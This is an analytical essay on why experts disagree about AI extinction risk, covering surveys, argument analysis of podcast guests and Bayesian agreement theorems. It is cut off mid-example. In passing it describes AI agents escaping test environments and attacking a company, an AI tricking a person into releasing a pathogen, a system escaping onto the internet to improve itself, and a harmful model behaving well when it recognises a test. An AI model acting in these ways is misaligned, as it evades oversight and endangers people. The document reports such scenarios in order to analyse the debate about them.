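# How to resolve disagreement about catastrophic AI risk between people who share no premises

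## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could wipe out humanity, and the gap between their estimates is unusually wide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, names two computer scientists at the ends of the range: Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun holds it to be effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is the field's half-joking name for that chance.)

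In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. Organized debate hardly moved the two groups towards each other, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. A smaller collaboration in 2023 looked for events that would change their minds.

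The "concerned" are people who think an AI catastrophe this century is fairly likely, and the "skeptics" are people who think it is very unlikely, though a skeptic may still want precautions.

### What an AI catastrophe would be

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. "Catastrophe" in the wider sense also includes disasters that most people would survive. In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of *Bloomberg*'s reporting. The best-known survey of AI researchers uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers a world in which people survive but have permanently lost any real say over their future.

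People who worry about catastrophic AI risk usually describe a future that begins with companies handing more and more work to AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal a person has set. An agent may choose dangerous or illegal means to reach that goal, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains. The worry is about later systems that are more capable than any person, which could arrive quickly if AI begins to help build better AI. If such a system pursued something its makers never intended, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

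The vaguest step is how software would then kill people. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* collected some answers. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, suggests that an AI could make organisms in an automated laboratory without needing to trick a person.

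Loss of control is only one route to catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses a list of four: people who use AI to do harm, competitive pressure that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in careless organizations, and AI that escapes human control. The survey question does not separate them. A researcher who fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens and one who fears the AI itself can both answer 10%, and readers can't tell from the number that their beliefs differ.

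### The concerned and the skeptics

The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that this figure is Hubinger's own, not the company's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Much of the coverage omitted both qualifications.

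Soares goes further, telling Scripps News that he means literally everyone on the planet dying and that he thinks this "the most likely outcome". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, was more tentative. He thought a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

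On the other side, LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he sees the biggest danger in "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will stand between people and most of the information they receive. Some measures to prevent a takeover could increase that danger. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, objects to the virus story on practical grounds. Making a working pathogen depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, he told Scripps News, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Developing drugs would be easy if design alone were enough.

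Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raises a different kind of objection. She argues that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning there must be some way to prove or disprove them. She is challenging the practice of making such claims without a test, rather than offering a low estimate that better arguments might raise. A concerned researcher who replied with a more careful percentage would therefore not address her objection.

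### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Named individuals are a poor guide to what their profession thinks. The newest figures for AI researchers as a group come from a large survey that AI Impacts, a research project, has run since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the results of the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The risk figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, researchers gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

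The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, though opinion may have shifted less than that suggests. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The new share, 51%, is at the top of that range. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so when nearly half of a group already says 10% or more, a few more respondents can move the median from 5% to 10%.

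The spread of researchers' estimates matters more here than the median, because a median of 5% or 10% does not mean that they agree. In Kauk's analysis of 1,321 answers to the general question in the 2023 round, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

All these figures warrant caution. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at these venues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023 because he thought many of the questions took the doomsayers' perspective for granted. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings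 produced similar answers. This is a fair answer to concerns about wording but a weaker answer to Dietterich's objection, since all four versions asked about outcomes similar to extinction.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation or job losses.

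### Estimates that answer different questions

Two estimates may differ partly because they answer different questions. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) record figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and second-hand figures from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a second-hand figure for LeCun. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, in which three mathematicians at Chalmers University gave the gloomiest answers. The table adds Hubinger's estimate and the AI Impacts median for comparison.

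| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Three Chalmers mathematicians | 60–80% | Extinction, or comparable permanent loss of human control | Before 2050 | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | None stated |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
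| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | None stated |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", which people define in different ways | Not stated | None stated |

Williams's 70% assumes no slowdown, so it can be much higher than an overall estimate. Someone who accepts it, but gives even odds to a slowdown and believes a slowdown would remove the danger entirely, would put the overall risk at 35%. Dates matter as much. 80,000 Hours notes that even skeptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic AI outcomes over a period of 1,000 years. Still, adjusting dates and definitions would not plausibly turn 0.01% into 50%, and most of that gap is real disagreement.

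### Probability, premise and prior

A probability in this dispute is a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident a person is that something will happen. None of these percentages is a frequency. Someone who says 10% is as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball at random from a bag of ten.

For everyday events, an outsider can check whether such confidence is deserved. If it rains on about a tenth of the days for which a meteorologist announced a 10% chance of rain, those forecasts are reliable. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction has not happened, can happen only once, and would leave nobody to do the checking. Humanity's survival would also do little to settle who was right. A person who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% is 90% confident that humanity will survive that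 decade, and a skeptic is only slightly more confident.

Because there is no record to consult, people reach their estimates by argument, and arguments start from premises. A premise may be a fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition, a value, or a rule about what counts as evidence. "AI will surpass people at every intellectual task within a decade" is a forecast. Xing's view of how hard it is to build a pathogen is a belief about causes. Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability is a rule about evidence. Such rules are also premises, though people seldom list them among their assumptions.

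A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts how OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Before that news, one reader may have had a prior of one in a thousand for an AI catastrophe, and another a prior of one in three. Both may have raised their estimates afterwards and remained far apart.

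People can disagree about what to base a prior on. Those who base it on earlier technologies will start with a low probability of catastrophe, because none of those technologies ended humanity. But that record will seem nearly irrelevant to anyone who agrees with Hinton that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves.

### Four meanings of "resolving" the dispute

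"Resolving" a disagreement can mean at least four things, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

The most obvious is convergence, where the estimates move closer together. Convergence is easy to measure but also easy to overrate, since two people at 50% and 0.01% who split the difference will meet at about 25% without having learned anything about AI. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Their answers clustered around 10%, with about a fifth of the spread found among human researchers. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models were probably trained on published polls of experts. Agreement that comes from repeating those polls adds no evidence about the risk.

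People can also make progress in a dispute by finding exactly where they differ, even if neither side changes its estimate of the risk. Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If two people trace their disagreement to a single claim, such as whether operators can always switch off a misbehaving system, they at least know what to investigate.

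Refutation requires more, because events or arguments must show that one side is wrong. For the reasons given above, this is nearly impossible for extinction itself. A side can be refuted only indirectly, when its nearer-term forecasts fail or when its existing beliefs turn out to contradict each other.

Finally, the parties may agree on what to do without changing their estimates. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Agreement on what to do can also be partial. Portfolio reports that 72% of the AI Impacts respondents wanted more research on AI safety, but they split almost evenly on the best pace for AI development over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current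 one and 34% a slower one.

The procedures in the following sections aim at different items on this list. Exchanging evidence aims mainly at convergence, and exposing inconsistency aims at refutation. Bets are meant to settle nearer-term questions, and a bargain over policy sets the estimates aside. Each procedure will be judged against all four meanings, including those its advocates do not claim for it.

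## Which premises the two sides do not share

The evidence so far suggests that the concerned and the skeptics accept many of the same facts and values. They differ mostly over what causes what, what will happen, and which methods of reasoning to trust. Because people can reach very different conclusions without starting from different premises, researchers have to break down what each side says and compare the parts to find out which premises they share.

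### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed 491 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews in which many prominent AI researchers, executives and critics have explained their views. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their results with the source and made the final decision.

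Speakers rarely state every premise. A guest who says that governments must act because AI will eliminate jobs also assumes that losing those jobs would be bad. The models added such unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to argue coherently. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed these additions. The models also labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a value or a definition.

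For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs, many of them between guests who had never debated each other. The models classified the two conclusions as contradictory in 82% of the pairs. Within those pairs they looked for divergences, which are points on which the two arguments make incompatible claims. Some divergences would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one, and the rest are called root divergences.

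If people disagreed equally about every kind of premise, each kind's share of the root divergences would match its share of all premises. In fact the two differ a good deal:

| Kind of premise | Example from the podcast | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
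| Fact | Even states avoid using bioweapons (LeCun) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts make up about 39% of the premises but 66% of the root divergences. Facts make up a larger share of the premises than of the root divergences. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance in which conclusions were sampled, except for the small gap for definitions.

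Fewer clashes over facts do not prove that the two sides agree on them, because a factual premise may go unchallenged when the other guest never mentions the subject. The figure for values depends heavily on what the models inferred, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. Koçak and colleagues reply that the 2023 collaboration, which gave opponents months to bring out unstated values, also traced the dispute mainly to causal models and forecasts.

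The method can detect a conflict of values. The researchers also compared Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman objected to AI replacing human company but did not challenge Kuyda's evidence that her product makes people feel less lonely. The models classified every disagreement between the two as one of values.

### How LeCun and Yampolskiy differ

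The comparison between LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the range, illustrates the percentages. LeCun argues that catastrophic AI risks are overstated and that developers can manage them by building AI gradually and adding countermeasures along the way. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven divergences between the two and classified three as roots.

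One root of the disagreement is how each side expects AI to develop. LeCun expects systems to get smarter gradually, starting with one about as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves, while malicious people also interact with them. The models traced four other disagreements to this one, including whether AI will become safer as it improves, as LeCun believes jet engines did.

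The two sides also make different causal assumptions about whether people could remedy an AI failure. LeCun thinks that people could use well-behaved AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy holds that people could not correct their mistakes after an existential catastrophe.

The last root is labeled "fact", but the two men disagree about whether the historical record applies to AI. LeCun observes that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy could accept this and still deny that we can learn anything from it about a disaster that nobody survives.

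Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute reduces to "three specific, researchable questions": whether AI capability will arrive gradually, whether friendly systems can stop a rogue one, and whether history is relevant. This seems too hopeful. We will learn the answer to the first over time, but only a real takeover attempt would fully test the second, and more historical evidence will not settle the third.

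Even the forecast may matter less than the models' coding suggests. Part of Yampolskiy's argument is that software would have to stay free of errors for a hundred years or more. Slow progress would do little to make that easier, so he could come to expect gradual progress and keep his conclusion. The two conclusions also do not strictly contradict each other. A person can believe, as most people do about air travel, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and that the risk is still manageable.

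The study's overall percentages have other limits. One host chose all the guests, and what they said may differ from what led them to their views. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries instead of the full interviews and checked only the extraction. For the later steps, which produced the percentages in the table, the researchers report how often the models agreed with one another. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

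### AI as a tool or as an agent

Many of the causal disagreements concern what kind of thing an advanced AI would be. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by the mechanism they relied on. The most common pessimistic mechanism, which 12 speakers described, was a highly capable system whose goals leave no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Five optimists, possibly including some of those ten, argued that humans design AI, so it lacks the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave to animals.

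The two clusters of opinion in Field's survey, AI as a tool and AI as an agent, divide in a similar way. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and one in ten took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in AI safety.

Participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Some participants held beliefs from both groups. The statement that people can always turn AI off had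 one of the widest gaps between professions, averaging 1.3 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among participants who knew this concept, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

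Field suggests that skepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, the dispute should be easier to settle than it looks, because explaining the research would resolve much of it. But the data support Field's suggestion only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

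A correlation also cannot show whether familiarity or concern came first. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about it, and people who find its premises implausible have less. The few safety researchers in the sample could account for part of the correlation, since they know the terms from their work and presumably chose that work because they were concerned. People who don't know a term may still accept the idea. Most participants did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

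In a more direct test, Field's survey randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no clear effect of any text. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the argument, because the texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage, a little over 20 per text.

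### Disagreement about method

Some skeptics, Khlaaf among them, object to the way the concerned argue. The five labels in the podcast study do not cover this objection because they leave out rules about what counts as evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk contain no testable hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, described in his own interview a specific chain of events in which a system finds security flaws, escapes onto the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching.

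The models classified the clash over testability as a disagreement about facts. The researchers classified two other cases, in which guests disagreed about the use of probability estimates, as disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. Some of the 19% for facts and the 11% for values is therefore disagreement about method. This matters because a person who rejects the other side's standards of evidence can accept every fact it cites and still not be persuaded, which philosophers call deep disagreement.

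The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that each requires the forecaster and the skeptic to share some basic assumptions.

The two sides disagree about whether forecasters can estimate AI risk from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from a reference class, a set of similar cases such as other drivers in the same city. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

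A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers, for example, have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and because they understand the physics, they can estimate how often a very large one will occur. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and governance, so forecasters are left with personal judgment, which they can defend only by pointing to their record on other questions.

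Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a good forecasting record proves little here, because someone who hugely overestimates very rare events could still have an excellent one. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

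This result depends heavily on the choice of questions. When the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred falls below 1%, so the second forecaster's flaw rarely shows. A test of only very rare events would expose it much sooner. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events should expect about five of them to happen, but if each event's true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Choosing a reference class is a harder problem, because someone who judges rare floods or bank failures well may still have no skill at judging AI.

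Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. A skeptic who calls the risk "negligible" could mean 1% or one in a million. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, and it gives numbers partly to help people disagree productively.

Suppose two people both see an 80% chance that companies will build AI systems capable of taking over. One thinks there is then a 50% chance that the systems do so, and the other thinks the chance is 0.1%. Their overall estimates, 40% and 0.08%, are far apart only because they disagree about how the systems would behave, so they should discuss that.

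Probabilities are worth stating because they can help two people find where they disagree, but the main objection is that they may be too weak to justify a law. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic activity and object only to its use in public policy. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

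### Why each side finds the other hard to understand

A year later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor described the problem more broadly. They see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, whose effects will be gradual because people and institutions take time to adapt. They contrast this with the worldview of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon. In their account, a worldview consists of assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of interpreting evidence that reinforce one another. A person who judges a single claim from the other worldview by their own assumptions will probably find it foolish.

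In exchanges with Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027. When Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025, the team asked about 2035 or 2045, and considered the lack of a concrete scenario a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios makes sense only to people who already hold the other worldview. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also thinks a great deal depends on whether AI will start to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss the question, because they expect obstacles outside the technology to limit AI's power even if it improves itself.

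The guide also contains evidence that the premises of a worldview are not this tightly linked, so settling one premise at a time may still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a reader can accept their economic argument that AI will spread slowly and still doubt their safety argument that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals. They also report good experiences with moderated conversations with people on the other side, and they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors.

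The guide qualifies the finding that the two sides seldom disagree about facts. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI 2027* disagrees with them even about things people can observe now, such as how fast AI use is spreading. The podcast study may have found few such disputes because interviewers seldom ask guests for the data behind their claims.

### How much the two sides share

The two sides do share some premises, most clearly about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and only 17% of Field's participants agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The two sides also accept many of the same facts about current AI, though they disagree about some, such as how fast it is spreading.

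The two sides' causal models overlap much less, especially on whether capable AI will develop goals of its own and whether people could correct it. They also start from different priors because they use different reference classes.

Finally, they differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. Moderate disagreement about each step can compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole argument a 26% chance, while someone who gives each step 50% gives it less than 2%.

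*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* addresses the worry that splitting an argument into many steps can bias the result. But using only a few steps can hide how many things must go wrong before a catastrophe happens. Catastrophe could also happen in ways the argument leaves out, so the product of the steps' probabilities is a minimum. These points may help someone who already trusts this kind of reasoning to do it better, but they give Andreessen, who wants a testable hypothesis first, no reason to adopt it.

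## Why shared evidence need not produce agreement

The dispute over AI risk can persist even without deep disagreement. Two people can accept the same standards of evidence, look at the same facts, make no mistakes, and still reach very different conclusions. Whether they do depends largely on their priors.

The standard model of correct reasoning is Bayesian. A Bayesian assigns each claim an initial probability, called the prior, and revises it by the rules of probability when new information arrives. The revised probability is called the posterior.

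### Why people with the same prior must agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. "Common knowledge" means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their estimates and trust each other meet this condition. They may have seen quite different evidence, and neither has to reveal it.

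The theorem holds because a person's estimate summarizes what they know, as Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015). If two colleagues started from the same prior and one is now much more worried, she must have seen something alarming, so her estimate alone gives the other a reason to worry more.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Anna's estimate is 70%, Ben's is 40%, and both figures are common knowledge. Imagine a third person, Clara, who has the same prior as they do but knows only what is common knowledge between them. Clara can't tell what Anna has seen, but she knows that Anna's estimate would be 70% in every case that is still possible. The average over those cases is also 70%, so that must be Clara's estimate. The same reasoning about Ben gives Clara 40%. She can't hold both estimates, so Anna's and Ben's estimates can't differ while both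 are common knowledge.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three, while the other sees tails and puts it at one in three. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one in two. If neither knew how often the other had tossed the coin, they would learn less from the first exchange and might need several rounds to agree.

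*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people who share a prior will always reach the same estimate if they take turns announcing and revising their estimates, provided each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information. They may repeat the same conflicting numbers many times before they suddenly agree, so the conversation can look like a deadlock.

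An example adapted from Aumann shows how a person can learn from hearing the same number repeated. A ball is in one of four boxes, all equally likely, and Anna and Ben each estimate the probability that it is in box 1 or box 4. Anna knows whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two. Ben knows only whether it is in box 4. The ball is in box 1, so Anna says 50% and Ben, who can't rule out boxes 2 and 3, says 33%.

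Anna then says 50% again. If the ball were in box 3, she would have known it was in box 3 or 4. Ben's answer would then have ruled out box 4, and she would have dropped to zero. Since she didn't, Ben rules out box 3 and moves to 50% as well.

Anna and Ben could each have worked out the other's first figure before they spoke. They still disagreed at that point, because Ben couldn't be sure Anna knew his figure. This is why the theorem requires common knowledge.

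Agreement reached in this way is not always well informed. Suppose two people each see a different one of two flipped fair coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although comparing the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that people would rarely have reached a different figure by sharing their evidence directly.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament debated at length and hardly changed their views, so they can't have met all of Aumann's conditions. They may have had different priors, but their failure to agree doesn't prove it. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. He also reports a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

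### The same evidence with different priors

The theorem fails without a common prior, because Clara would need to have both Anna's prior and Ben's in the proof. Two people with different priors who have seen the same evidence can tell each other everything they know and still keep their different estimates, since neither learns anything from the other's number. Aumann acknowledges that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the priors differ innately.

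Two people can agree on how strongly evidence supports a claim and still disagree about the claim because they started with different odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Suppose a concerned person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, which are odds of 1:3 and 1:999. Each updates by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If they agree on a ratio of 10, their odds become 10:3 and 10:999, or about 77% and 1%.

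| Agreed likelihood ratio | Concerned person | Skeptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (reassuring evidence) | 3% | 0.01% | 3 |
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 25% | 0.1% | 25 |
| 10 | 77% | 1% | 76 |
| 55 | 95% | 5% | 90 |
| 999 | 99.7% | 50% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | 99% | 1 |

The concerned person's odds are 333 times the skeptic's in every row, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. The gap between their probabilities grows to about 90 percentage points before it narrows. Someone who saw the two at 77% and 1% might accuse the skeptic of ignoring the evidence, although both gave it the same weight.

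Percentage points are a poor measure of progress in this dispute, and the two sides would learn more by comparing their odds before and after a piece of news. If the ratio between their odds stays the same, they agree on what the news means and differ only in what they believed before. If the ratio changes, they disagree on what the news means and can discuss that.

Ten independent findings, each twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,024, more than the 999 the skeptic needs to reach even odds. Ten reports of the same incident, however, would count only once. The skeptic would reach even odds only when the concerned person was already almost certain, and that may be too late to prevent a catastrophe that can unfold quickly.

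### Whether opinions merge in the long run

The last row of the table suggests that enough evidence will lead people to agree whatever their priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. Unlike Aumann's theorem, which is about people with the same prior and private information, theirs is about people with different priors who watch the same stream of data.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains when shared evidence will bring two people's forecasts together. They may disagree about how probable things are, but neither may give zero probability to anything the other considers possible. If they meet this condition and the data never run out, each person can be certain that the two sets of forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close.

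QuantEcon simulates two people who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by expecting heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. They disagree more about longer sequences, and their probabilities for at least one statement about future tosses still differ by 23 percentage points. Halving that 23-point gap takes about four times as many tosses.

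Most skeptics probably meet the theorem's condition. No evidence could move someone who gave catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, but even LeCun's reported figure of under 0.01% leaves room for some risk. The theorem is still of little help, because it guarantees agreement only as the amount of data grows without limit, and humanity will not see AI transform the world hundreds of times.

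It also guarantees agreement only about future observations. As Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, people can agree on those and still disagree about what the observations mean. Inspectors who found radioactive residue at three sites in a country would suspect a secret weapons programme. If they found it in every building, they would start to suspect their instruments, because the same readings are evidence about both the country and the instruments.

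Acemoglu and colleagues use a simple model to show how this can keep people in disagreement forever. Two people want to know whether the world is in state A or state B. Their priors for A are one third and two thirds, and both watch the same endless series of signals, each "a" or "b". The first person expects the signals to match the true state almost exactly 70% of the time, and the second expects almost exactly 75%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are meaningless.

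If 70% of the signals are "a", the first person becomes almost certain of A. The second person expected either 75% or 25%, so he concludes that the signals are meaningless and keeps his estimate for A at two thirds. If the figure is 75%, the second person becomes almost certain of A and the first stays at one third. Whatever the frequency, their estimates remain at least a third apart. Each is also nearly sure from the start that he will learn the truth and that the other will not.

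Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some tiny amount of doubt about the signals is enough to produce lasting disagreement, however close a model comes to guaranteeing agreement. Whether doubt has this effect depends on how people treat signal frequencies far from what they expected. Opinions can also move closer together for a long time before they separate, so a period of convergence does not show that a dispute is ending.

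In the AI dispute, there is more than slight doubt about what the evidence means. Several years without a disaster could mean that the technology is safe, or that it is not yet powerful enough to be dangerous.

### How one event can move two people apart

A single event can even push two people in opposite directions. Both can be coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability.

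Imagine that a company tests a new AI model for dangerous behaviour and finds nothing wrong. Anna thought beforehand that there was a 40% chance that the model had harmful goals, and Ben thought the chance was 10%. They agree that a harmful model would behave very carefully if it could recognize a test. They also agree that a harmless model would sometimes do something clumsy that looked suspicious, whether or not it recognized the test. They even agree on the chance of a clean result in each case:

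| | Model can recognize tests | Model can't recognize tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 90% | 10% |
| No harmful goals | 60% | 60% |

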